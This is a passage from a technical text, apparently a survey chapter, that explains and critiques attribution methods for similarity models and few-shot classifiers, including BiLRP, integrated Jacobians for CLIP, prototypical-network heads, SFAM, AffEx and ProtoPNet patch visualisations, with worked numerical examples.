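The fixed-length version is easier to read, but it hides the effect a coordinate has by lengthening the embedding. Without its second coordinate, z would be (3, 0) and its similarity to the reference would be 1, so that coordinate lowers the similarity by 0.4 even though its attribution is zero. An object that appears in only one of two photographs can lower their similarity in the same way, by lengthening that photograph's embedding without adding to the dot product.

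Zhu and colleagues tested this choice on a network trained on bird photographs. Grad-CAM located the bird correctly in 16.7 per cent of images when they differentiated the cosine, and in 48.3 per cent when they differentiated the dot product. They attribute the gap to normalisation, which introduces the factor 1 − zᵢ²/|z|² into the gradient and so gives the largest coordinates less weight. In the example, this factor reduces the first attribution from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384. The result is a good reason to use the dot product for finding objects, but it does not show that the rest of the photograph had no effect on the cosine.

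Using Euclidean distance can change the explanation again. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(z, z′), so its attributions contain the same information as those for cosine similarity, with the opposite sign. For other embeddings, the two sets of attributions can differ considerably. The squared distance between (3, 4) and (1, 0) is 4 + 16 = 20, so the second coordinate accounts for 80 per cent of this total, though it contributes nothing to the dot product.

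### Why one map per image is incomplete

Take the encoder with the matrix W again, and compare x = (1, 0) with x′ = (0, 1). The embeddings are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their dot product is 1, even though the two inputs have no active feature in common. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, write the dot product for such a linear encoder as a sum over pairs of features:

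Wx · Wx′ = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ

where wᵢ is column i of W. The only term here that isn't zero combines the first feature of x with the second feature of x′. Removing either feature reduces the similarity to zero, so the whole similarity of 1 belongs to the pair. Separate maps would give 1 to each of the two features, which adds up to twice the similarity.

When more features are active, separate maps may not show which ones matched. If x and x′ are both (1, 1), the similarity is 5, and the pairs contribute as follows.

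| | First feature of x′ | Second feature of x′ | Map of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature of x | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second feature of x | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Map of x′ | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Another encoder could multiply the first feature by √2 and the second by √3. It would give the same similarity and the same maps, (2, 3) for both inputs, but it would match each feature only with its counterpart. The same maps could therefore come from this encoder or from one that gets 2 of the 5 points of similarity by matching different features.

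Scoring features one at a time can be enough to explain which parts of a document made it match a given query, because a map of the document can divide the similarity exactly among those parts. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes that such methods do not suffice for similarity models. But a map of the document can't show which word of the query each part matched.

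Zhu and colleagues tested whether the information about pairs is useful. They took a network trained to match street-level panoramas with aerial photographs of the same place, and used its maps to estimate how far each aerial photograph had been rotated. When they used the brightest point in each image's separate map, the estimate was within 3.5 degrees of the true angle for less than 12 per cent of 8,884 pairs. When they used the brightest point in the panorama's map and the aerial point that matched it best, this rose to over 16 per cent. For one pair with a true angle of 30 degrees, the separate maps gave 211.9 degrees and the matched points gave 31.9. The improvement is modest, partly because roads look much the same from opposite directions.

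The pairs can also reveal mistakes. In a search for people with similar shoes, one result contained no shoes. The map of matching points showed that the network had matched the red shoes in the query with a red purse.

### BiLRP

For a nonlinear encoder, a simple way to score pairs of input features is to take the second derivative of the similarity y and multiply it by both features:

Rᵢⱼ = xᵢ x′ⱼ · ∂²y / ∂xᵢ ∂x′ⱼ

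Hessian × Product, as Eberle and colleagues call it, is the counterpart of gradient times input for pairs of input features, and it has the same noise in deep networks. Their method, BiLRP, replaces the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation, using the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions.

Passing relevance back for every pair would be impractical. Two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels have 49,152 values each, which makes about 2.4 billion pairs, and the hidden layers have many pairs of their own. But the dot product is a sum over the coordinates of the embeddings, so the calculation splits into separate parts for the two images. If φₘ is coordinate m of the embedding, then

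BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′)

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first map by every entry of the second. One runs ordinary LRP once per coordinate for each image and combines the maps only at the end.

In the linear example, the first coordinate of the embedding of x = (1, 0) is 1 and its map is (1, 0), while the second is 0 and its map is (0, 0). For x′ = (0, 1), both coordinates are 1 and both maps are (0, 1). Multiplying the two maps for the first coordinate gives 1 for the first feature of x with the second feature of x′, and 0 for all other pairs. The second coordinate adds nothing because its map for x is all zeros. The result matches the direct calculation.

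The pair scores are guaranteed to add up to the similarity only if the similarity is a dot product, the layers are of the ReLU type (including max pooling) and all biases are zero. VGG-16, the classifier that Eberle and colleagues used for photographs, has biases. The layer they compared has 8,192 values for an image of this size, so they used a random projection to reduce these to 100. Their maps therefore explain an approximation of the original similarity.

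One test of BiLRP used a task with a known answer. A small network learned to count the matching digits in two sequences of six, so a correct explanation should identify the pairs of matching digits. Hessian × Product found most of this structure but added spurious negative scores. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 reduced these and agreed better with the correct pairs. In a real network, the correct pairs are not known, so they cannot be used to choose γ. The test also assumes that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation, which LRP does not guarantee.

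The method was more persuasive when the maps suggested a hypothesis that could be tested separately. When Eberle and colleagues compared faces using the last feature layer of VGG-16, the matches covered little more than the eyes or nose, while an earlier layer matched much more of the face. They suspected that the last layer had lost information that face recognition needs. On a dataset of 605 people, linear classifiers identified 62 per cent of the test images from the earlier layer's features and only 19 per cent from the last layer's, which supported this hypothesis.

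BiLRP also showed that a high similarity score can be misleading. The network rated pairs of old astronomical illustrations as very similar even though their content was rotated. BiLRP attributed the similarity mainly to fixed elements at the centre and border, so the high scores are weak evidence that the network recognised the rotated patterns.

### Integrated Jacobians

Text encoders usually contain attention and layer normalisation, for which BiLRP's guarantee doesn't hold. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients instead, which requires only that the model be differentiable. A Siamese encoder applies the same network to both inputs. Their method starts from four similarity scores f, where a and b are the two inputs and r_a and r_b are uninformative reference inputs, such as a row of padding tokens:

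f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

Anything that depends on only one of the inputs cancels out, and what remains depends on both. For a dot product of embeddings, this quantity equals

Σᵢⱼ (a − r_a)ᵢ · (J_aᵀ J_b)ᵢⱼ · (b − r_b)ⱼ

The integrated Jacobian J_a contains the derivative of every embedding coordinate with respect to every input value, averaged along the straight line from r_a to a. Each term of the sum is the attribution for one pair of input values, and adding the terms for each pair of tokens gives a token-by-token table. In one example, the table linked "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

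The attributions add up to the similarity itself only if the three scores that involve a reference are zero. To make them zero, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's embedding from every embedding, which turns the reference's embedding into the zero vector. Cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector, so they also replace it with the dot product. Both steps change the scores, so the encoder needs further training.

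They describe the loss of accuracy as modest. On a standard test of sentence similarity, their best model's rank correlation with the correct ratings (times 100) fell from 87.6 to 85.9. Both figures use the cosine, but the attributions explain the dot product. With the dot product, the adjusted model reached only 82.6, 5 points below the original model's 87.6.

The number of steps needed for the average depends on the layer. When Möller and colleagues attributed the same model's similarity score to its ninth layer, 50 steps reduced the error to about 0.005. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and for earlier layers 2,500 steps were not enough. Attributing the score to a late layer takes less computation, but each token's vector there already contains information from the rest of the sentence.

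Looking only at the strongest pairs can be misleading. The top 5 per cent of token pairs added up to 77 per cent of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when at least 78 per cent of the pairs were included. Many pairs had negative scores, so many faint cells in the table may largely cancel a few bright ones.

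Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP have a similar structure, as Opitz and colleagues point out. Both multiply two matrices, one for each input, but they compute the matrix entries differently. Both also need a backward pass for every embedding coordinate of each input. For embeddings with 768 coordinates, that is 1,536 passes, and integrated Jacobians repeat them at every step along the path.

### Captions and images

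CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) applied integrated Jacobians to CLIP without retraining it. They used a black image and padding tokens as references, and assumed that similarities involving a reference are close to zero.

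If that assumption is wrong, the attributions still add up to the combination of four scores, but not to the similarity. Suppose an image and its caption have a similarity of 0.30, the black image and the caption 0.15, the image and the padding 0.18, and the two references 0.12. The attributions then add up to 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.09.

Moeller and colleagues chose a word in the caption, such as "clock", and checked whether the image patch with the highest attribution for that word lay inside a box around the object. The table gives the success rate for OpenAI's original CLIP model on two sets of captioned photographs.

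| Method | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying hidden token and patch vectors | 38.1 | 37.4 |
| InteractionLIME, a version of LIME for pairs | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Interaction-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM for pairs | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.1 |

Integrated Jacobians also did best when the researchers removed image patches in order of attribution, while Interaction-CAM did slightly worse than a random order. When they removed words instead, InteractionLIME did about as well as integrated Jacobians on one CLIP model and better on another.

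In a further test, which used neither boxes nor blanked-out patches, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In a sample of 100 COCO pairs that they annotated by hand, the similarity fell in 95.2 per cent of cases, and so did the attribution between the replaced word and the object's region. With automatically generated captions, the similarity fell in 89.1 per cent of cases and the attribution in 74.1 per cent. The attributions thus mostly followed changes in the model's output on inputs that look like ordinary captions.

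Pairwise attributions can show mismatches as well as matches. In photographs with two different objects, the attribution between a word and the object it named was positive 97.1 per cent of the time, and between a word and the other object it was negative 65.6 per cent of the time. A single map of the photograph would add these values together.

Moeller and colleagues also used the method to judge the models. For a CLIP model trained on the public LAION dataset, the success rate on COCO rose from 63.3 to 83.2 per cent after further training on COCO captions. They conclude that the original model had not linked some words firmly to objects. That is plausible, but a low success rate can also mean that the explanation failed. About half of the clear failures involved scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together, so the model might actually use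 the whole bathroom to match the word "sink".

### Masking both inputs

One can also score pairs using only the model's outputs. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, mask random selections of image patches and words, record the similarity each time and fit the function

e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ + Σᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ

to the results. The sums include only the patches and words left visible, and eᵢⱼ is the score of a pair. The method, FIxLIP, is similar to LIME with pairs added. It works directly with cosine similarity and requires no gradients or reference with a similarity of zero. A setting p gives the probability that each patch or word stays visible, and values above 0.5 keep the masked inputs closer to normal ones.

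Because the two encoders are separate, FIxLIP can encode 100 masked images and 100 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption to get 10,000 similarities from 200 encodings. The number of feature pairs is still a problem. A CLIP model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues often score only the 5,880 pairs of a patch and a token, or only the features that seem most important individually.

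Giving each feature the score eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ turns the pair scores back into an ordinary map. Setting p = 0.5 splits each pair's score equally between its two features. For the table of pairs that added up to 5, with features masked by zeros, this gives 1 and 1.5 for the features of each input, which again add up to 5 across both inputs. But this map no longer shows which features matched. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) uses the same framework to explain a CLIP model for biomedical images and text.

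A more recent method, from Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli's *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026), combines masking with existing attribution methods to measure how much one feature changes the attribution of another. It holds feature i in place, masks the others in different combinations, recomputes the attribution of i each time and divides the changes among the other features with the Shapley rule. In the comparison of (1, 0) with (0, 1), gradient times input gives 1 to the active feature of x. Masking the active feature of x′ reduces that attribution to 0, so all of it comes from x′.

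One feature's influence on another can differ from the influence in the other direction, which a single score for the pair can't show. The effect a feature has alone, plus the influences of the other features on it, equals its original attribution exactly. Baniecki and colleagues applied this method to a gradient-based map for MetaCLIP-2, a recent CLIP model, and measured how caption words such as "black" and "dog" changed each other's effect on the similarity. Because the parts always add up to the original attribution, the method can show how a map came about, but it keeps any errors in that map.

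## Few-shot classifiers

Few-shot classifiers sort inputs into classes defined at test time by a handful of labelled examples. They compare embeddings and turn the comparisons into one score per class. They have no fixed classification head because the classes change from task to task.

Suppose a biologist has one labelled photograph of each of five beetle species and wants to identify the species in a new photograph. Researchers call this task a "5-way 1-shot" episode. The labelled photographs are the support set, and the new one is the query. Training usually consists of many such episodes drawn from a separate set of classes, as described in *Few-Shot Classification with Feature Map Reconstruction Networks* (Wertheimer, Tang and Hariharan, 2020).

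Prototypical networks compare the query with one point per class. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, average the embeddings of each class's support images to get its prototype pₖ. If z is the query's embedding, the class score that goes into softmax is the negative squared distance:

Sₖ = −|z − pₖ|²

Relation networks learn how to compare images instead of using a fixed distance. In *Learning to Compare*, Sung, Yang and colleagues (2017) add up the feature maps of each class's support images and stack the result with the query's feature maps. A relation module of two convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers then gives each class a score between 0 and 1.

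### A linear head made from the support set

Liao, Akpudo and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning*, state that class activation maps cannot explain such models, because the models have no fully connected layer as a classifier. For prototypical networks this is wrong. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

Sₖ = −z·z + 2pₖ·z − pₖ·pₖ

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax. As Snell and colleagues point out, the rest is a linear model with weights 2pₖ and bias −pₖ·pₖ. The difference between two class scores is therefore linear in the query's embedding:

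S₁ − S₂ = 2(p₁ − p₂)·z + p₂·p₂ − p₁·p₁

The support set determines a new head for every episode. Snell and colleagues did not apply this to explanations, but we can work out the consequences by hand. If z = (3, 1), p₁ = (2, 0) and p₂ = (0, 2), the squared distances from z to p₁ and p₂ are 2 and 10, so the scores are −2 and −10, which differ by 8.

| Quantity explained | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Sum |
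|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1's score, gradient times input | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| Difference, gradient times input | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| Difference, measured from the midpoint of the prototypes | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In the first row, both coordinates seem to count against class 1, although the query is much closer to that class's prototype. The attributions also don't add up to the score of −2. The gradient of this score is −2(z − p₁), which shrinks as the query approaches the prototype and vanishes when they coincide, so a perfect match would give a blank map. The cause is the term −z·z, one of the shared functions that Srinivas and Fleuret described.

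The difference between the scores avoids this problem, as contrasts do for ordinary classifiers. Its attributions (12, −4) add up to 8 because these two prototypes are equally long and the constant is zero. For other prototypes, some of the difference would remain unassigned. One can prevent this by using the midpoint m = (p₁ + p₂)/2 as the baseline, since a query there would be equally far from both prototypes:

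S₁ − S₂ = 2(p₁ − p₂)·(z − m)

Here m is (1, 1) and the attributions are (8, 0). The query's second coordinate is 1, halfway between the prototypes' values of 0 and 2, so it favours neither class.

With more than two classes, one can explain the log-odds of a single class. For the class with prototype p₁, the gradient of the log-odds is 2(p₁ − q), where q is the average of the other prototypes, weighted by the probabilities of their classes.

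### Class activation maps without a stored head

To get from the embedding to the image, suppose that the encoder ends in global average pooling. Then z is the average of the feature vectors A(i, j) over all cells, and the difference divides exactly among the cells:

M(i, j) = 2(p₁ − p₂)·(A(i, j) − m)

The average of M over the cells is S₁ − S₂. This is class activation mapping with weights from the support set.

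Some prototypical networks do not pool their feature maps. For photographs of 84 by 84 pixels, the encoder of Snell and colleagues produces 64 feature maps of 5 by 5 cells, which form an embedding of 1,600 values, so each cell has its own weight in the linear head. HiResCAM would still divide the difference exactly, apart from the constant, but Grad-CAM would average the weights over the cells and could mark the wrong ones.

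With cosine similarity, the difference between two classes' scores is also linear in z, except for the factor 1/|z|, which is the same for every class. One must then decide whether to hold the embedding's length, |z|, fixed, as when explaining the similarity of two images.

Liao and colleagues are right about relation networks, but only for the original form of class activation mapping. It needs a single weight per channel, which relation networks lack because several layers with ReLUs follow the feature maps. Grad-CAM can still be computed because the relation score is differentiable, but neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee when several such layers follow the feature maps. Liao and colleagues also list RISE among the methods that need a fully connected classifier, but RISE needs only an output score, and every few-shot classifier produces one for each class.

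### Relevance propagation from similarity scores

In *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) adapted LRP to few-shot classifiers. They believed this was the first attempt to explain such models. For relation networks, they start the backward pass from the class score, as usual. But models that use cosine similarity or distance give every class a positive score, so the LRP maps for different classes look alike.

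Sun and colleagues therefore turn the K similarities sₖ into probabilities, using softmax with a scale factor β, and start the backward pass from

R = log((K − 1) · P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability of the class being explained. R is zero when P is 1/K, the probability of a random guess. In a 5-way episode, a class with a probability of 0.6 starts with log 6, or about 1.79, and a class with a probability of 0.1 starts with −0.81.

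As the paper describes it, this correction only multiplies the whole map by a constant, because it changes LRP's starting value, which LRP divides in fixed proportions. An invented example has two classes, A and B, and β = 7, the value Sun and colleagues used for their cosine model.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to A's similarity | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Contributions to B's similarity | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
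| Corrected map for A | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Corrected map for B | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| Contrast, 7 × (A − B) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The map for B changes sign but keeps its pattern, and feature 1 ranks well above feature 2 in both corrected maps. The contrast shows that the two features separate the classes equally. Sun and colleagues report that maps for wrong labels contain more negative evidence, and some of that evidence may come from the negative starting value alone.

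Sun and colleagues also use the epsilon rule for linear layers but the z-plus rule for convolutions, which makes maps for different classes converge. Some differences remained. For a photograph of an African hunting dog, the relation network's map for "lion" marked the legs, and for a photograph of a lion, the map for "cuirass", a piece of armour, marked a round contour. But Sun and colleagues judged these maps by eye.

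They mainly wanted to improve training. They scaled each feature's relevance to lie between −1 and 1, multiplied the feature by 1 plus this value, and trained the model to classify correctly with the reweighted features, in most cases alongside the ordinary ones. The table gives percentage accuracy in 5-way 5-shot episodes. They trained the models only on miniImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The cross attention network compares images by cosine similarity.

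| Test images | Relation network | With LRP | Cross attention network | With LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 72.7 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 80.9 |
| Birds | 58.8 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 66.6 |
| Cars | 38.9 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| Places | 66.5 | 66.9 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| Plants | 47.4 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 53.3 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The gains were small for the relation network, and with one example per class its accuracy on places fell from 50.9 to 50.6 per cent. Higher accuracy also doesn't show that the maps were faithful, because reweighting features differently for each class may raise accuracy regardless of what the weights mean. The experiment did not include weights from other explanation methods.

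### Similar Feature Activation Map

The method that Liao and colleagues propose in place of class activation mapping is the Similar Feature Activation Map (SFAM). It gives the most weight to channels in which the query and the class resemble each other. Let vₙ and sₙ be channel n of the pooled feature vectors for the query and for the class, let dₙ = (vₙ − sₙ)², and let D be the sum of dₙ over all N channels. The weight of channel n is

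ωₙ = (D − dₙ) / ((N − 1) · D)

SFAM rescales these weights so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1, multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds up the results. The rescaling removes D and N, which leaves

(d_max − dₙ) / (d_max − d_min)

Liao and colleagues tested SFAM on photographs of 50 bird species that the model had not seen in training, in 10,000 episodes of 5-way 1-shot classification. They drew a box around the bright part of each map and counted the map as correct if this box overlapped enough with a box around the bird. SFAM's maps were correct for 69.74 per cent of the images, compared with 62.31 per cent for Grad-FAM, the next best method. On an image retrieval model that uses cosine similarity, the figures were 69.08 and 60.34 per cent.

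This is good evidence that SFAM finds birds, but a few small calculations that are not in the paper show that it can miss the reason for a decision. Suppose the pooled vectors have two channels, and the query is (5, 2), class A is (5, 0) and class B is (5, 9).

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Squared distance to B | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| SFAM weights for A | 1 | 0 | |
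| SFAM weights for B | 1 | 0 | |
| Contribution to the difference between A and B | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Only channel 2 places the query in class A. SFAM gives all the weight to channel 1, which is identical in both classes, so it produces the same map for A and B. A channel that responds to any bird would behave like channel 1, which may be why SFAM locates birds so well.

For cosine similarity, Liao and colleagues offer a proof that a channel's weight rises with its contribution to the similarity. They overlook that the weight also falls as the squares of the channel's values in the query and class vectors grow. Suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the class is (0.6, 0.8, 0), both of length 1. The first two channels each contribute 0.48 to a similarity of 0.96, and the third contributes nothing. But the two vectors have the same value in the third channel, so SFAM gives it a weight of 1 and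 the others 0. In a ReLU network, a channel that averages zero has a feature map that is zero everywhere, so SFAM's map would be blank.

### Pooled vectors and the model's own score

The few-shot test has a further mismatch because Liao and colleagues ran it on the Feature Map Reconstruction Network (FRN) of Wertheimer and colleagues, which reconstructs feature maps instead of comparing pooled vectors. FRN collects the feature vectors from every cell of a class's support images. It then approximates each cell of the query's feature map as a weighted sum of these vectors, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The class score is the negative average squared error of this reconstruction, multiplied by a learned constant.

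Wertheimer and colleagues designed FRN this way because average pooling discards spatial detail that may be needed for fine distinctions. The two comparisons can favour different classes, as shown by an invented example that has two cells per image and ignores the penalty on large weights.

| | Feature vectors of the two cells | Pooled vector | Squared distance between pooled vectors | FRN's average error |
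|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (1, 1) | | |
| Class A | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Class B | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

The pooled vectors match A perfectly, but FRN predicts B because it can rebuild the query's cells exactly from B's cells and not from A's. SFAM's weights therefore come from a comparison that the tested model does not make.

FRN hardly needs a separate explanation method, because it reconstructs each query cell independently and its score is a sum over cells. Subtracting A's error from B's in each cell gives a map that adds up to the difference between the two scores, apart from constant factors. None of these papers includes this map. It would be exact for the cells of the final feature map, but not for pixels.

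### Attribution to the support images

Maps of the query treat the support set as fixed, so they do not show how the support images affect the prediction. If a few-shot classifier makes a mistake, the user may want to know which support image, or which part of it, caused the error. For a prototypical network, the term 2pₖ·z can be divided exactly among the support images because the prototype pₖ is the average of their embeddings, but −pₖ·pₖ cannot, because it includes products of different images' embeddings.

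*Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for segmentation, where the model must mark every pixel of the query that belongs to the class. Each support image comes with a mask that outlines the object. Many such models compute a matching score between every position in the query and every position in the support images. The paper's method, Affinity Explainer (AffEx), uses these scores directly.

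For each query position q, AffEx applies softmax to the scores, which gives a weight a(q, s) for every support position s. The attribution of s for a region of the query is the average, over the positions q in the region, of

a(q, s) / Σ a(q′, s)

where the sum runs over all query positions q′. For example, suppose that two query positions give three support positions the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The attributions for the first query position are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.33. The first support position has the largest weight but not the largest attribution, because both query positions match it equally. AffEx then averages the maps from different layers and makes attributions outside the support mask negative.

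The usual objection to attention weights, that they omit the value vectors, is weaker here. DCAMA, one of the models tested, uses the support mask in place of value vectors, so adding the mask's sign restores what the weights omit.

To test the maps, De Marinis and colleagues kept only the 1 per cent of support pixels with the highest attribution, set the rest to zero and measured how much segmentation accuracy the model lost. They included a baseline that ignores the model and returns the support mask with a little noise. The table gives the loss in percentage points with one support image from COCO, and a smaller loss is better.

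| Method | DCAMA | DMTNet | SANSA | GF-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.8 | 23.5 | 64.5 | 46.8 |
| Noisy mask | 27.1 | 16.2 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Gradient | 33.9 | 20.2 | 50.8 | not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.2 | 20.5 | 52.9 | not applicable |
| LIME | 26.4 | 14.1 | 50.9 | 42.5 |
| AffEx without the mask | 19.8 | 11.0 | 35.6 | 32.2 |
| AffEx | 17.2 | 10.5 | 29.3 | 29.6 |

On the first three models, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than the noisy mask, and AffEx did clearly better. On GF-SAM, the noisy mask did best by a wide margin. GF-SAM uses the matches only to choose a few points, and a separate decoder then outlines whole objects around them. De Marinis and colleagues conclude that a weak AffEx result shows that the decoder determines the output. A weak result could also mean that the explanation is poor, but they have separate evidence for their conclusion.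 Lowering the strongest half of the matches reduced accuracy by 31 per cent for GF-SAM, 58 per cent for DCAMA and 83 per cent for INSID3, another model that relies on matching.

They left Grad-CAM out because its maps have the size of a convolutional layer's output and do not align with the support images. This doesn't seem to be enough reason to exclude it, since the encoder also produces feature maps for the support images, and one could apply Grad-CAM to those where the model is differentiable. AffEx also works on a feature grid and, as its authors acknowledge, ignores how much of the image each cell depends on. All their tests used a single class, so the results don't show how support images of competing classes affect each other.

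### Prototypes that stand for parts

Some classifiers include the comparison with examples in their design, so that the explanation is part of the prediction. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced for ordinary classification. Its prototypes stand for parts of objects, such as a beak, instead of whole classes. It classifies an image in four steps:

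1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors.
2. The network computes the distance d between every cell and every prototype, and turns it into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity in the grid.
4. A linear layer adds up these similarities, with different weights for each class.

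During training, the network periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image, so that users can see each prototype as an actual image patch. *This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of such models, says people consider ProtoPNet interpretable because the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data.

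*Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to few-shot classification. Its model, LE-ProtoPNet, learns a set of visual concepts and measures how strongly each appears in an image. It averages these values over a class's support images and compares the averages with the query's values by cosine similarity. To avoid overfitting, it keeps a pre-trained network fixed and trains only small additions to it. In 5-way 5-shot episodes, its accuracy was 4.2 to 8.7 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier self-explaining models.

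The final cosine similarity is a sum with one term per concept, and each term is that concept's exact contribution to the match. Locating a concept in the image is harder, because convolutions and layer normalisation lie between the grid of local features and the concept values.

### Do the patches show what the model used?

ProtoPNet's decision depends on its prototypes by construction, but a separate step produces the picture shown to the user. This step enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image and cuts out the region with the highest similarity. The result is a post-hoc saliency map, which can highlight the wrong part of the image even if the decision does depend on the prototypes.

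In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this step in ProtoPNet and in ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They blacked out up to 2 per cent of the pixels, starting with the most important according to the map, and measured what share of the similarity to the prototype remained. For ProtoTree's prototypes on bird photographs, enlarging the grid left 98 per cent, hardly better than the 99 per cent for a random map. PRP (Prototype Relevance Propagation), a version of LRP for these models, left 78 per cent. For ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 and cropped photographs, enlarging the grid worked much better, leaving 39 per cent, compared with 31 for PRP and 77 for a random map.

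The choice of map can make a model look biased. About a third of ProtoTree's prototypes (35.4 per cent) seemed to show background instead of a bird when mapped with enlarged grids, but only 0.5 per cent did with PRP. Some backward rules outline the main object regardless of which parts of the image the network uses, so the lower figure alone would be weak evidence for PRP, but the deletion test also favoured it.

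Even a correctly located patch may not mean what it seems to. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) added noise to photographs and changed where ProtoPNet found a prototype, such as a bird's head, while the network still classified the photographs correctly. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes an attack in which someone with access to the model replaces its prototypes with features from unrelated images to make the prototypes uninformative. Both methods work because two patches can be close in the network's feature space without looking alike to a person.

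### How many prototypes guarantee the answer?

ProtoPNet shows only the few prototypes with the highest similarity. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem using two penguin species and five prototypes.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
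|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and image 2 scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. The network classifies the two images differently, but if it shows only the top prototype, the explanation for both is the royal beak.

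Soria and colleagues add prototypes in order of decreasing similarity until the explanation guarantees the class. At each step, they assume that every prototype not yet included has the similarity, between zero and the lowest value included so far, that most favours another class. For image 1, the royal beak alone is not enough, because the other similarities could be as high as 8, and emperor could then score 216 against 120 for royal. Adding the emperor neck patch limits the others to 3. The least favourable scores are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so these two prototypes guarantee royal.

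Trained networks usually need far more prototypes. ProtoPNet needed an average of 24.9 for photographs of cars and 239.3 for birds, and it needed fewer than ten only for handwritten digits. It generally needed more for wrong answers than for correct ones. For cars, it needed an average of 140.6 for wrong answers and 12.3 for correct ones.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to other kinds of prototype model. The table gives the results for 200 bird species.

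| Model | Accuracy (per cent) | Average number of prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 |
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 |

The weights in PIP-Net's last layer are never negative and mostly zero, so only a few prototypes can affect any one class. The numbers vary greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 38 for PIP-Net. They also depend on how many prototypes a model has, so they don't measure interpretability alone. Computing more detailed explanations, which specify the image cell as well as the prototype, exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian model.

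### What a sanity check should vary

The original randomisation tests randomise a classifier's trained weights or its training labels. In a few-shot classifier, the support set also determines the scores, so randomising the encoder tests only part of what a map should depend on. None of the works described here gives a complete test. The test in the table is only a proposal, derived from the linear head of prototypical networks.

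| What to vary | What a faithful map of S₁ − S₂ should do | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | change, as for other networks | Liao and colleagues randomised FRN's layers |
| Support labels | reverse its signs if the two classes swap labels | none with a support set |
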